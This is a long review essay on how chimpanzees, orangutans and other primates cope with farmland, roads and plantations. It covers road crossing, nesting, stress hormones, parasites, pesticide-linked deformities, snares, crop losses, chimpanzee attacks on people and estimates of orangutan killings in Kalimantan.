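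The team placed 21 cameras on chimpanzee paths, about 650 metres apart, and ran them for a year from July 2017. They counted two sets of photographs from one camera as separate events only if they were at least half an hour apart, which gave 1,392 chimpanzee events and 1,734 human events. Twice a month they scored the ripe fruit on 17 kinds of tree, 11 wild and six cultivated, and combined the scores with the number and size of those trees around each camera. They used a statistical model to estimate how heavily the chimpanzees used each spot in each half-month, given the fruit there and the distance to villages, roads and fields.

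Chimpanzees and people used much the same places. The chimpanzees passed cameras on the farmed land about as often as cameras in the main block of forest. Spots with many people had somewhat fewer chimpanzees (a correlation of −0.36), but the result was not statistically significant. With only 21 cameras, a real effect of that size could easily fall short of significance, so mild avoidance remains possible. Inside the forest the two species were active at different times, but their active hours overlapped more on the farmed land.

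The model's clearest results were for villages and roads. Chimpanzees used land more heavily the farther it was from a village, which fits a fear of people, but also the closer it was to a road. The roads are gravel tracks up to six metres wide, used mostly by walkers, cyclists and motorcyclists, and they run through the core of the range and along the forest edge. Chimpanzees probably use the land beside them because of what grows there. Ripe fruit on wild oil palms also drew chimpanzees, though the effect was small.

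Bersacola and colleagues argue that chimpanzees override their fear and enter villages for oranges, limes and papayas when wild fruit runs short. Their estimate of the effect is positive, but its 95% interval runs from −0.014 to 0.039, so the data are compatible with no effect. Village fruit also ripens from October to January, when wild fruit is scarce, so a chimpanzee that comes for oranges in October may be hungry or may simply prefer them. Bersacola and colleagues think their results "strongly" suggest nutritional need rather than preference alone. They have photographs of a chimpanzee entering Caiquene for oranges in October, but their evidence on its reasons is weak. The evidence that chimpanzees mostly keep their distance from villages is much stronger. Local people describe similar behaviour on a smaller scale, with chimpanzees making detours around newly planted fields.

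### Crossing roads

The roads at Cantanhez carry little traffic. In western Uganda, chimpanzees encounter paved roads, and at Sebitoli, according to *Between forest and croplands*, a busy road divides the community's range into northern and southern parts.

Before the Bulindi study, primatologists had analysed chimpanzees' road crossing only at Bossou and Sebitoli, from about 30 crossings at each. Tellier and colleagues' summary of that work says the chimpanzees looked right and left, waited before stepping out and paid attention to one another, and adult males took the most dangerous positions, usually at the front and the back. At Bossou they waited longer at the wider of two roads and crossed it faster. At Sebitoli they crossed in subgroups of about two, perhaps because the gaps between vehicles were short. Mothers there did not always wait for their young or agree to carry them.

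At Bulindi, Tellier and colleagues analysed film of 129 crossings from November 2018 to December 2021. The chimpanzees had crossed this road for generations, but in 2018 the authorities widened and tarmacked it, and vehicles now reach 120 km/h on some stretches. Field assistants who were already following the chimpanzees went ahead to film when a crossing looked likely. Their films give these estimates of how often a chimpanzee of each kind behaved in a given way:

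| Behaviour | Males aged 10 or over | Females aged 10 or over | Younger chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a position at the front or back | 41% | 30% | 11% |
| Guarded, reassured or waited for others | 36% | 21% | 8% |
| Checked for traffic or held back | 88% | 81% | 67% |
| Moved at a run or a fast walk | 21% | 61% | 85% |

As in the two earlier studies, males played a protective role, but two of them performed 36 of the 53 protective acts by males. Males also sat down in the road or moved out of a vehicle's way only at the last moment, behaviours that nobody had described at Bossou or Sebitoli.

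Young animals are probably at greatest risk, because they were the least careful and the hardest for drivers to see. In 34 of the 190 groups and subgroups that crossed, at least one youngster crossed without its mother, and some of these youngsters were only four or five years old. The only death Tellier and colleagues report is that of an adult female. A taxi hit her before the road was widened or traffic sped up, on a stretch where the authorities later built two speed humps.

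It is harder to say how well the chimpanzees judge the danger. They made 80 crossings on the 200 metres between the humps, where cars are slow and bushes grow close to the road, and 49 on the next 730 metres, where cars are fast and there is little cover. Per metre, they crossed about six times as often on the safer stretch. But they could also reach that stretch through thick vegetation, without walking past houses, so they may have been avoiding people rather than cars. They moved faster when traffic was heavy, but they didn't time their crossings for quiet periods, and they checked for traffic less on the fast stretch.

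Tellier and colleagues measured each chimpanzee's wait from the moment the first one stepped out, so an animal that crossed late in a large group was recorded as waiting a long time whether or not it was watching the cars. This probably explains part of why recorded waits were longer in larger groups, and perhaps also why they were longer for males, who often came last, than for females.

Tellier and colleagues suggest that the Bulindi chimpanzees grew used to the road when it was untarred and traffic was slower. If so, they have not adjusted to the faster traffic. The assistants, whom the chimpanzees knew and who sometimes asked drivers to slow down, may also have kept them calm. In a part of Sierra Leone with about a third of Bulindi's population density, chimpanzees generally avoid roads. Bonobos on a dirt road ran, or leapt from tree to tree, when a single cyclist approached.

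### Who leaves and who stays

Besides causing collisions, roads can make it harder for females to move between communities. Male chimpanzees stay for life in the community where they were born, while females usually move to another when they grow up, which keeps communities from inbreeding. At Bulindi, females were more reluctant than males to cross exposed ground. They made up a third of the community but only 17% of the chimpanzees that crossed the fast stretch of road, and they went there more often when they were sexually receptive and travelling with males. A young female looking for a new community has to cross such ground without the males she grew up with, and often without knowing the way. Born Free's *The city chimps* describes two such females, Rosette and Tabitha, who took a wrong turn in the countryside around Bulindi.

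No one has yet measured whether wide tarmac roads reduce the number of females who move. The chimpanzees around Bulindi are not yet cut off. More than 260 of them, in ten or more communities, live outside the reserves between the Budongo and Bugoma forests.

Living near people also changes how chimpanzees group together from hour to hour, but not always in the same way. Tellier and colleagues cite research in which chimpanzees move in smaller subgroups in risky places, nest closer together and call less where people are numerous. At Bulindi the average party includes 46% of the community, a high share that is typical of small communities, and parties on farmland contain proportionally fewer females than parties in the forest. Yet the Sebitoli chimpanzees visited the maize in larger parties than they formed in the forest. Small parties are harder to notice, while large ones are better at spotting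 and facing danger. Which works better presumably depends on whether people chase the chimpanzees or fail to see them.

### Sleeping in planted trees

Chimpanzees usually build a new nest each night, so they need suitable trees every evening. At Wagaisa they made 40% of their nests in eucalyptus, an introduced timber tree. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Flexibly Use Introduced Species for Nesting and Bark Feeding* documents the same habit across the farmland between Budongo and Bugoma. At Caiquene–Cadique the most common nest tree is the oil palm, which grows both inside and outside the forest.

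The chimpanzees can sleep in planted trees, but the trees' owner can fell a eucalyptus stand in a few days. A group with most of its nests there will then need another stand nearby.

Logging also changes where apes nest. Gorillas sometimes nest in recently logged areas because the low plants they eat grow where the canopy has opened, though two studies found fewer gorilla nests in such areas. Chimpanzees more often move away, in one case to steep slopes that loggers do not reach. The pattern may reverse near villages. *Variation in behavioral traits of two frugivorous mammals* (Tédonzong, Willie et al., 2020) compared nest sites in Cameroon and found that gorillas avoided settlements, while chimpanzees did not do so consistently.

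### Orangutans between forest fragments

There is much less research on how orangutans use altered land than on how chimpanzees do. In *Navigating Anthropogenic Landscapes*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Victoria in Canada, Gilbert (2023) gathered 56 studies of apes changing their behaviour in response to people. Chimpanzees appear in 46 of them and orangutans in four.

Bornean orangutans, especially big adult males, sometimes leave the trees and walk, even in unlogged forest. Sumatran orangutans come down much less, probably because of tigers. Walking lets orangutans cross land where the trees no longer touch, including oil palm, where they cannot swing from crown to crown. The nests at Kinabatangan suggest that some animals spend the night among the palms, but the orangutans at Batang Serangan made little use of them. These findings fit the view that oil palm suits orangutans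 better as a route between forest fragments, with some food on the way, than as a home. Nests cannot show how many orangutans set out across an estate and reach forest on the other side, so researchers would have to track individual animals to find out.

Young male orangutans leave the area where they were born and may roam for years, while females tend to settle next to their mothers, the reverse of the pattern in chimpanzees. When a company clears part of a forest, a male can move on, but a female is more likely to stay in what is left of her range, often with an infant that will need her for years, and to share it with other females displaced by the clearing. A male walking through an estate is doing roughly what he would have done anyway. He may father young in the next fragment, but he cannot start a new population if no females live there. Sightings of males among the palms are therefore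 weak evidence that orangutans could resettle a fragment from which they have disappeared.

### Which changes go with injury

Gilbert later expanded her thesis with Ammie Kalan, who heads a great ape research group at the same university. Their paper, *A review of great ape behavioural responses and their outcomes to anthropogenic landscapes* (2025), narrowed nearly 2,500 studies to 96, which together cover all seven species. According to Mongabay, apes most often responded to logging and the conversion of land to crops. Their most common responses were eating crops, changing where they nested or how often they reused a nest, and travelling along or across roads and paths.

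Gilbert and Kalan linked eating crops and using human paths to stress, injury and death, but found no such consequences of changes in nesting. In the thesis's 56 studies, every injury or death appeared in work on either crop feeding or road crossing. UVic's short announcement, *New paper on great ape behavioural responses* (2025), does not distinguish between the responses, which gives the impression that new nesting habits also lead to harm.

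This difference probably arises because apes come within reach of snares, dogs, angry farmers and cars when they eat maize or cross roads, whereas they are usually getting away from people when they move their nests.

The methods of study may also account for some of the difference. Nest researchers mostly count nests, often without seeing the animals, so they would rarely notice an injury and could easily miss a fall in births. Researchers who study crops and roads are more likely to see accidents because they work where accidents happen. Gilbert treats the effects of new nesting habits as unknown, and suggests that apes who nest in smaller groups may have fewer chances to learn from one another.

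The reviews have another bias that is harder to correct. Hockings and colleagues wrote that animals on land dominated by people adjust quickly, migrate or perish. Gilbert kept only studies that linked human activity to a change in ape behaviour, or that followed the outcome of such a change. A group that failed to adjust and died out would be included only if researchers had observed this happening. The large number of studies of adjustment therefore does not show that apes usually adjust.

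### New habits and a shrinking repertoire

Chimpanzee communities behave differently, and young chimpanzees learn much of this behavior by watching their elders. Some communities crack nuts with stones, while others never do, even where nuts are plentiful. In 2002 the primatologist Carel van Schaik proposed the disturbance hypothesis, that human activity erodes these traditions. It can do so by wiping out the groups that hold them, destroying the rich habitat where apes tolerate each other at close quarters, or thinning and splitting populations so that the young have fewer animals to watch.

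Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 with records of 31 behaviours in 144 chimpanzee communities. Gilbert reports that chimpanzees were 88% less likely to show a given behaviour where human impact was high. This is a relative figure averaged over all the behaviours, so it does not mean that any one community has lost 88% of what it used to do. For example, a behaviour with a 50% chance of occurring in a community far from people would have about a 6% chance in a heavily disturbed place.

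Because Kühl and colleagues compared different communities rather than the same ones over time, some of the gap may have other causes. People may have settled mainly where chimpanzees already had fewer traditions. Chimpanzees that live near people are also often shy, so some of their behaviours may have gone unrecorded. *Inter-community behavioural variation confirmed through indirect methods in four neighbouring chimpanzee communities*, a fairly short study at Cantanhez, reports behaviours that are rare or absent in other known communities, some of which leave hardly any trace, and notes that behaviours can vanish and resurface years later. Even so, patchy records alone seem unlikely to produce a difference as large as 88%. There is little else to check the figure against, since Kühl's study was the only one of Gilbert's 56 to document a loss of behavioural diversity.

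Chimpanzees on farmland can take up new habits while losing old ones, because habits appear and disappear by different processes. To start eating papaya, a chimpanzee needs a papaya tree and some boldness, and others can copy it within sight of the village. To keep up nut cracking, a community needs the right trees and stones, skilled adults, and several years in which the young can sit beside them. Clearing a forest makes it easier to start eating papaya but removes the conditions for nut cracking. Researchers who record only new habits would therefore see a group that gained three habits and lost six as more flexible.

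The total number of different habits in a species can shrink even if every community gains as many as it loses. Old habits differed from place to place, but new ones are much the same because fields and roads are similar everywhere. If ten communities each give up a tradition unique to them and all take up crop feeding, the species loses ten habits and gains one.

Change in itself is not the problem for chimpanzees. *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity* found that they show a wider range of behaviours where conditions vary, and suggests that this flexibility may help them survive a changing climate.

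The same researchers warn that some chimpanzee communities may struggle as people break up their habitat and behaviours disappear. The environmental variation that favoured a broad repertoire was seasonal or stretched over thousands of years, whereas Bulindi lost most of its forest in eight years.

Monkeys offer a rough parallel. *Integrating culture into primate conservation*, a 2025 review, reports that black howler monkey groups in Mexico had twice the behavioural repertoire in larger habitats as in small forests. It also reports that farmland grew by more than 300% between 1987 and 2017 at sites where Brazil's bearded capuchins crack nuts with stones. The capuchins' tradition depends on the palms that bear the nuts, and at one site rising temperatures were associated with fewer of them.

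Nobody yet has good evidence on whether losing such traditions makes a population die out sooner, or on how gaining new behaviours affects its survival. Apes on farmland do things that their forest relatives do not, but *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (2026) describes the long-term consequences of these new behaviours for the populations as not well understood.

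## Stress, disease and injury in farmland apes

Apes on farmland could keep feeding and nesting while their health declined, and observers might not notice. Researchers avoid darting wild apes, which can fall from trees or catch human diseases during capture. Instead, researchers rely on shed hair, dung, photographs and the occasional dead body. These can show what an ape has been exposed to, but seldom whether the exposure shortened its life or caused it to lose an infant.

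### Stress hormones in shed hair

Cortisol is a hormone the body releases under strain. It makes stored energy available and slows less urgent processes such as growth. This helps an animal in the short term, but over months high cortisol weakens the immune system and lowers fertility in both sexes. Growing hair takes up cortisol, so a few centimetres of hair reflect cortisol levels over several months, whereas dung reflects roughly one day.

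Carlitz, Miller and colleagues (2016) collected hair from 195 chimpanzee nests in north-western Uganda, the region that includes Bulindi, for *Measuring Hair Cortisol Concentrations to Assess the Effect of Anthropogenic Impacts*. Their farmland group was a community of 27 chimpanzees at Kasongoire that lives in strips of riverside forest inside a sugar-cane plantation and has severe conflicts with people. They compared it with two communities in the intact Budongo forest, one that tourists visit and one with little or no human contact. They also sampled the Bugoma forest, where people log illegally.

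| Community | Season | Nests | Of which new | Mean cortisol (picograms per milligram of hair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasongoire, sugar cane | 1 | 14 | 14 | 2.35 |
| Budongo, little human contact | 1 | 49 | 7 | 0.52 |
| Budongo, little human contact | 2 | 38 | 5 | 1.63 |
| Budongo, tourists | 1 | 29 | 14 | 1.07 |
| Budongo, tourists | 2 | 20 | 11 | 1.18 |
| Bugoma, logging | 1 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Bugoma, logging | 2 | 15 | 2 | 0.8 |

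The raw averages exaggerate the gap between Kasongoire and Budongo, because cortisol fades from hair as a nest ages and every Kasongoire nest was new. Carlitz and colleagues corrected for this and still found significantly more cortisol at Kasongoire than at Budongo in the comparable season (p = 0.03). The result also held when they used only the 35 new nests.

A bigger problem is that Kasongoire is one community sampled in one season. In the Budongo community with little human contact, average cortisol was three times as high in one season as in the other, and Carlitz and colleagues presume that people were not the cause. Something else, perhaps food or weather, can evidently change cortisol greatly. Farmland life may well have raised cortisol at Kasongoire, but fourteen nests are weak evidence that it did.

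Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret. *Effects of Tourist and Researcher Presence on Fecal Glucocorticoid Metabolite Levels*, a study of wild macaques, explains that a raised level means the body needs a lot of energy, for any number of reasons. A chimpanzee that is short of fruit could have the same reading as one that dogs chase every week. A high reading also doesn't show that the animal is failing to cope, since releasing cortisol is part of how animals cope. To find out whether raised levels lower survival or breeding, researchers would have to follow the same females and count their infants for a decade or more, because births are five or six years apart.

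### Gut parasites at Bulindi

McLennan, Hasegawa and colleagues (2017), in *Gastrointestinal parasite infections and self-medication in wild chimpanzees surviving in degraded forest*, examined 432 dung samples from Bulindi by microscope. They collected the samples in two three-month periods in 2012 and 2013, when the community had 19 chimpanzees. They could not tell which chimpanzee had left each sample, so their percentages are shares of samples, not of chimpanzees.

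Of the samples, 99% contained at least one kind of gut organism, with an average of 3.3 kinds per sample. The most common, found in 80%, was a harmless single-celled organism that probably helps digestion. Three worms that can cause disease were also common: threadworms (58%), nodular worms (48%) and hookworms (44%).

These figures are ordinary for wild chimpanzees, and other East African communities have similar or higher rates of the same worms. McLennan and colleagues found 16 kinds of organism at Bulindi, compared with 13 in a survey at Budongo and 17 in one at Gombe in Tanzania, though the number depends partly on how hard researchers look. Every organism they could identify to genus or species also lives in chimpanzees in less disturbed places. The only organism likely to have come from people or livestock was *Giardia*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, which they found in 1.6% of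 samples.

A later survey of Bulindi's people, livestock and wild primates, *Sparse Evidence for Giardia intestinalis, Cryptosporidium spp. and Microsporidia Infections in Humans*, found few infections with *Giardia* or two other kinds of gut parasite. This is surprising, given how much contact there is. Villagers sometimes defecate at field edges and in the forest, and researchers have found chimpanzee knuckle prints in fresh human faeces. People, cattle and chimpanzees also use the same streams.

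Results from other sites are less reassuring. McLennan and colleagues cite a study at Cantanhez that found *Giardia* most often in chimpanzees living in the fragmented parts of the park. Of two communities in Kibale, the one whose range people had altered more had more hookworm-like eggs in its dung. Farmland may therefore increase some infections without introducing new ones.

Chimpanzees sometimes swallow bristly leaves whole, which speeds up the gut and flushes out nodular worms. At Bulindi, McLennan and colleagues found whole leaves in 48 of 406 droppings (12%), compared with 4% or less at other sites. The Bulindi chimpanzees may have heavier worm burdens, but the researchers could not check this because they recorded only whether eggs were present, not how many. The researchers suggest that the chimpanzees may be responding to general gut discomfort from several infections at once.

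An adult female that died in a collision with a vehicle had intestinal lesions of the kind nodular worms cause. She was well nourished, and nobody had seen signs of illness in the month before her death. Worms can lower breeding success even in an animal that looks healthy, and a single case cannot rule that out.

Besides parasites, apes can catch human respiratory viruses, which have killed many chimpanzees at long-term research sites. Researchers there now wear masks, keep 7 to 10 metres away and stay out of the forest when ill. Mitani and colleagues point out that such rules cannot apply in most places where people and apes meet. The risk from shared water is easier to reduce. *Apes and agriculture* warns that apes face more disease where shrinking water supplies force them to drink at fewer places. According to IUCN's *Bulindi Area*, a conservation project at Bulindi provides villagers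 with boreholes, which should mean fewer trips to the forest streams.

### Leprosy at Cantanhez

In 2021 a team led by Kimberley Hockings reported leprosy in wild chimpanzees at Cantanhez. Camera traps had filmed adults with hair loss, pale patches of skin, lumps on the face and misshapen hands, and the damage worsened over time, as it does in people with untreated leprosy. Because other diseases also damage the skin, the team tested chimpanzee dung to confirm the diagnosis and found DNA of *Mycobacterium leprae*, the bacterium that causes leprosy.

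Leprosy in the chimpanzees at Cantanhez is not clearly a result of living on farmed land. The chimpanzees live among villagers, but leprosy usually spreads through long, close contact, which they do not have with people. The same team also confirmed leprosy in chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, which do not live among farms. The two populations carried different strains, both rare in people. The bacterium could have come from people long ago, from another animal or from the environment.

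### Pesticides and deformed faces at Sebitoli

Farming is a more plausible cause of the facial deformities at Sebitoli. Krief, Berny and colleagues (2017), in *Agricultural expansion as risk to endangered wildlife*, reported that 16 of the 66 chimpanzees they monitored had abnormal faces. Eleven had flat noses, four had missing or misshapen nostrils, and one had a cleft lip. They knew of only one case, a male with a cleft lip, among the more than 300 chimpanzees that researchers follow in three other parts of Kibale. People may overlook a slightly flat nose, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A camera beside a maize field also filmed at least 6 baboons with damaged noses in a troop of 35.

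Wildlife rules forbid taking blood or tissue from the chimpanzees, so the team tested their surroundings. It found the insecticide chlorpyrifos in fresh maize kernels at an average of 0.352 milligrams per kilogram. That is about 35 times the European limit for maize that people eat, though well below the limit of 3 milligrams for animal fodder. At that concentration, a 43-kilogram male would reach the acceptable daily dose for a person of his weight after eating about 120 grams of kernels, less than one cob. Regulators build wide safety margins into such limits, so exceeding one does not mean the animal is poisoned.

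Fish gave the clearest comparison. Ten from a river in the chimpanzees' range contained chlorpyrifos, imidacloprid (which coats the maize seed that farmers plant) and a breakdown product of the banned insecticide DDT. Ten fish of the same species from a stream inside the park, away from farm run-off, contained none of the 150 substances the laboratory tested for.

The paper's evidence from soil and river mud is much weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract reports average pesticide levels above recommended limits in both, but the results describe only traces of the DDT breakdown product, too small to measure.

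Krief and colleagues propose that the pesticides disrupt thyroid hormone, which helps shape the face before birth. Chlorpyrifos, DDT and the fungicide mancozeb can all interfere with the hormone, and people born with a severe lack of it have had similar sunken noses. The explanation is biologically plausible, but the team did not show that mothers of affected infants had taken in more pesticide than other mothers.

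Iodine deficiency is another possible cause of the deformities. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, but it is scarce in the soils of many mountainous regions, and people in western Uganda often lack it. Krief and colleagues think a shortage could make the deformities worse but is not the main cause, since chimpanzees elsewhere in Kibale are largely unaffected. The baboons had much more destructive lesions, which yaws might also explain. This bacterial infection can eat away the nose, though the team saw no open sores.

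Heredity is harder to rule out than Krief and colleagues suggest. None of the known mothers had a deformed face, and three had two affected offspring each. The team interprets this as a sign that chemicals acted in the womb, but a recessive gene would produce the same pattern. They consider inbreeding an unlikely main cause because two species are affected, but that argument depends on the baboons and chimpanzees having the same condition, which is uncertain. They accept that the causal link "remains to be verified".

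Later work has strengthened the evidence of exposure. Krief et al. (2023) screened river water for 511 pesticides and found 18 in the western part of the Sebitoli range, where the chimpanzees used to feed on maize. According to the Natural History Museum's *Endangered chimpanzees contaminated with pesticides flame retardants*, researchers have since measured pollutants, and the hormones they might affect, in the dung of chimpanzees and three other Kibale primates. Dung samples come closer than river water to showing what the animals absorb. But flame retardants come from manufactured goods such as furniture and electronics, so not all the contamination is from farming. To test the link between pesticides and deformities, researchers would need to measure pesticides in pregnant females and then see which infants are affected.

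### Injuries from snares

People around Kibale set snares for antelopes and wild pigs. A snare is a noose, often of wire, that tightens when an animal pulls against it. A chimpanzee is often strong enough to break free, but the noose stays on its wrist or ankle and cuts off blood flow, and the chimpanzee can lose fingers, a hand or a foot.

Snares probably cause many of the injuries at Sebitoli, but the published totals do not separate them from other causes. Krief and colleagues reported that 30% of the chimpanzees had limb deformities in early 2015, including both poaching injuries and birth defects. Couturier and colleagues reported that over 25% had a disability of some kind. One adult male, Aragon, has a deformed nose and no left foot, and it is not clear whether the two have the same cause.

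Maimed chimpanzees can still get about, and some crossed the trench to the maize. But researchers see only the survivors, so the share with old injuries understates how many have been caught in snares, because it leaves out any that died of infected wounds. The snares are there because people who want meat live within walking distance, not because of the crops, and a chimpanzee that never entered a field could still step into one.

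### Crops as food, and the next generation

Crops could make up for some of this harm. A better-fed female might conceive sooner and produce more milk, so more of her infants might survive. *Apes and agriculture* argues that the costs often outweigh the nutritional benefits, because apes that use farmland also risk snares, retaliatory killings and disease. *Between forest and croplands* similarly contrasts a short-term gain in food with later harm, and calls for research into fertility. Measuring the net effect would require comparing birth and death rates in groups that eat crops with those in similar groups that do not.

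A few observations at Sebitoli suggest breeding problems. Three adult females had no genital swellings, which normally accompany fertility in chimpanzees, and no dependent offspring for at least nine years. Krief and colleagues had identified 18 adult females, so this is about one in six. Two of the three were also missing fingers, and one was about 40, so injury and age are possible explanations, as is pollution.

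The same group of identified chimpanzees had only five infants under three years old. If all 18 females were breeding at the usual rate, they would have had about ten births in three years. Some infants would have died, some of the females were probably too young or too old to breed, and shy mothers with newborns may have been missing from the list. Five is low enough to justify a closer look, but it does not show that the community is failing to replace itself. The Sebitoli chimpanzees also have plenty of wild fruit, so the maize they eat probably matters less to them than crops do to a group with little forest.

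IUCN describes the population at Bulindi as formerly declining and now stable, and credits conservation work, including tree planting and support for villagers' livelihoods. The recovery therefore cannot be attributed to crops.

The most direct warning about infants comes from monkeys. iDiv's *Use of habitat for agricultural purposes puts primate infants at risk* reports that infant deaths among wild southern pig-tailed macaques in Peninsular Malaysia rose sharply with frequent visits to oil palm plantations. Predators, encounters with people and pesticides may each account for some of the deaths. Some pesticides build up in a female's body and pass to her infant during pregnancy and through her milk. Mongabay's *Shocking mortality of infant macaques points to dangers of oil palm plantations* (2024) adds that mothers with longer gaps between births pass on more of these chemicals, and that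 some infants had malformed faces, though the evidence implicating pesticides is indirect.

If that explanation is right, orangutans should be especially vulnerable, because their births are so far apart. But the orangutans at Batang Serangan fed little in oil palm, so their exposure may be much lower than the macaques'. The chimpanzee results cannot show how vulnerable orangutans are, because orangutans live mostly alone and have fewer chances to infect one another. Testing the idea would mean following orangutan mothers in plantations for many years, and Mitani and colleagues note that few long-term studies of any great ape have taken place outside protected areas.

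## Farmers' losses, attacks on people and the killing of apes

Snares and cars usually hurt apes by accident, but people also kill apes on purpose, to protect crops, out of fear or for meat. Researchers seldom witness these killings or farmers' crop losses, so most of the evidence comes from asking people afterwards.

### What apes cost farmers

McLennan and Hill (2012), in *Troublesome neighbours*, report on interviews with 134 people in 12 villages at Bulindi between May and August 2007, when loggers and tobacco growers were clearing the forest around a community of at least 25 chimpanzees. Chimpanzees ate crops from their gardens, 53% said, but 64% said chimpanzees did little damage compared with other animals, and another 26% said they did none.

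When the interviewers asked which animals did the most damage, 66% of people named baboons, 66% tantalus monkeys and 34% colobus monkeys. Only five people (4%) named chimpanzees. Baboons and monkeys eat staples such as maize, cassava and potatoes, whereas the Bulindi chimpanzees took mainly fruit and sugarcane. The five people who named chimpanzees grew sugarcane, bananas or cocoa, and each claimed to have lost the whole crop. If they are right, chimpanzees did severe damage to a few households' crops, though little to most.

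Those five may not be entirely right. McLennan and Hill did not measure crop damage, and they found signs that people overstated some losses and understated others. Cocoa growers said they had abandoned their plots because chimpanzees ate all the pods, but the breakdown of Uganda's cocoa industry in the late 1970s and 1980s is a likelier reason. Some growers of cash crops also said they wanted compensation. But only four people mentioned losing guavas, which villagers regard as children's food, although chimpanzees, judging by their dung, ate guava more often than any other cultivated fruit.

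The mild assessment at Bulindi also depends on what the chimpanzees there eat. Chimpanzees at Sebitoli eat maize, a staple crop, and McLennan and Hill expect that people at Bulindi would become much less tolerant if their chimpanzees started eating staples too. The frequency of visits also matters. At Bossou, Hockings and colleagues recorded crop feeding an average of 22 times a month during the papaya study, and 45 times in the busiest month.

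Orangutans seem to trouble fewer people. In an interview survey in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, 15% of those who had seen an orangutan near their village said there had been conflict over crops at some time. About half of them called it rare, and a third said it happened weekly or monthly.

Crop-loss figures leave out the time people spend guarding fields and the fear of meeting an ape. One man at Bulindi said that parents could not leave children alone at home in case chimpanzees came to the house, and could not send them to guard the garden against baboons in case they met chimpanzees there. Eighteen people (13%), 14 of them women, said they or their children were afraid to enter the forest for firewood or water when chimpanzees were near, and that they sometimes went without. At least three residents cut down fruit trees to keep chimpanzees away from their homes. Women were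 more likely than men to say they feared chimpanzees, though men may be less willing to admit it.

### Attacks on people

Three-quarters of the people interviewed at Bulindi considered chimpanzees dangerous. The most detailed record of attacks, *Attacks on Local Persons by Chimpanzees in Bossou, Republic of Guinea* (Hockings, Yamakoshi and colleagues, 2010), lists 11 between 1995 and 2009. Three happened outside the chimpanzee group's usual range, when a male had gone off with a female to mate. Most took place on paths, on a road, or in fields and orchards beside the forest. All fell between March and October, when farmers are busy in the fields and, for most of that time, wild fruit is scarce.

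In ten of the 11 attacks the victims were children aged between 18 months and 12 years, and in seven of those ten no adult was with them. A man was present at only one attack, and he had a disability. Nobody died, but four victims had very serious injuries. In the worst case, in October 2004, children were throwing stones at chimpanzees when an 18-month-old boy fell from his mother's back. An adult male chimpanzee dragged him into the forest and badly wounded his abdomen, then dropped him when adults chased it. The chimpanzee broke off the attack in all five cases where an adult chased it.

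Researchers saw only one of the 11 attacks, so the cause of most is unknown. Hockings and colleagues strongly suspect that one bold male, Yolo, carried out the attacks between 2003 and 2007, when he was rising in rank. If so, the Bossou record is better evidence of how dangerous one individual can be than of how dangerous chimpanzees are in general.

Chimpanzee attacks in western Uganda have been worse. Richard Wrangham and colleagues documented eight cases around Kibale between August 1994 and September 1998 in which chimpanzees severely injured or killed children aged six months to five years. The chimpanzees ate parts of the victims they carried off, came as far as 182 metres from the forest edge, and twice took a baby from the doorway of a house. They never attacked a child who was with a man. Unlike the Bossou attacks, these look like hunts.

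Other attacks in Uganda seem to have been defensive. At one site in Hoima, the district that includes Bulindi, both recorded attacks apparently began when people speared a chimpanzee, struck at it with machetes or set dogs on it. At Bulindi, chimpanzees attacked two children in 2007, apparently the first attacks there. Residents thought children had probably provoked the first of the two.

Researchers may make chimpanzees bolder by getting them used to people. The Bossou chimpanzees are thoroughly habituated, but those in Hoima were not, so chimpanzees can become dangerous without being habituated by researchers. They can also live among farms without attacking anyone. At Caiquene–Cadique, where chimpanzees cross roads and enter orchards, villagers had reported no attacks when Hockings and colleagues wrote, and women and children showed very little fear.

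Recent news from Uganda suggests that attacks are continuing and may have become more common. In Masindi district, local leaders counted at least 11 people attacked and two infants killed in seven months (allAfrica, *Uganda*, March 2026). The latest victim was a three-month-old whose mother had gone to Budongo Forest to collect firewood. In Mubende, a chimpanzee seized a one-year-old and broke the child's arm while the mother was in her garden (allAfrica, *Uganda*, April 2026). Neighbours said they no longer fetched water or firewood, and that the trouble had begun when people cut down a nearby forest. *As forests vanish, chimpanzees are turning into human threat in Kagadi* (Serugo, July 2026) describes chimpanzees entering villages, gardens and trading centres around Muhorro, where people had lived alongside them for generations.

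The Masindi count matches Bossou's total for 15 years, but the two are not comparable as rates. The Masindi figure covers several communities near a large forest, while the Bossou record covers mainly one village and one small group of chimpanzees. The Masindi figure also comes from politicians and residents who were asking the government for help. The Masindi and Mubende reports describe the same kind of victim as the older records, a very young child close to the forest with no man nearby.

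Chimpanzees cause a small share of the harm done by wild animals in Uganda. Hockings and colleagues cite a tally of 636 attacks on people between 1923 and 1994, of which baboons and chimpanzees together carried out 5.4%, or about 34. But they write that a single attack can arouse much more hostility and panic than a persistent but milder problem such as crop feeding.

### Counting the killings in Kalimantan

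It is harder to establish how often people kill apes, because killing them is a crime. Meijaard, Buchori and colleagues (2011) investigated this in *Quantifying Killing of Orangutans and Human-Orangutan Conflict in Kalimantan, Indonesia* by interviewing 6,983 people in 687 villages. Eighteen conservation organisations did the fieldwork between April 2008 and September 2009. They randomly selected 40% of the 1,717 villages inside the orangutan's known range or within five kilometres of it, balancing the sample across areas at high, medium and low risk of land-use change. They interviewed about ten people in each village, and 89% of the interviewees were men.

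To check that people could tell an orangutan from other animals, interviewers showed everyone photographs of nine mammals, including the Bornean gibbon and the red langur, a monkey similar in colour to the orangutan. The team used answers about orangutans only from people who recognised the orangutan and at least one of those two. This removed 17% of respondents, including 37% of the immigrants from other parts of Indonesia. The team also left out contradictory answers, such as when someone said they had never seen an orangutan but also claimed to have seen one in the past year.

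Of the 4,732 reliable respondents who answered the question, 232 (4.9%) said they had killed an orangutan. Most reported killing one or two, but one claimed 70 and another 100. The team estimated the total for the whole region in three ways, leaving out anyone who claimed more than 20.

| Basis of the estimate | Orangutans killed per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People's own killings over their lifetimes | 2,540 | 1,970–3,100 |
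| Killings reported for the past year, added up within each village | 1,750 | 1,700–1,790 |
| Killings reported for the past year, averaged within each village | 785 | 750–815 |

For the lifetime estimate, the team turned each person's total into a yearly rate:

killings per year = orangutans killed ÷ (age − 13)

The youngest person who reported killing an orangutan was 13. The team scaled the result up to all males aged 15 or over in the orangutan's range, leaving out women because only eight reported killing one.

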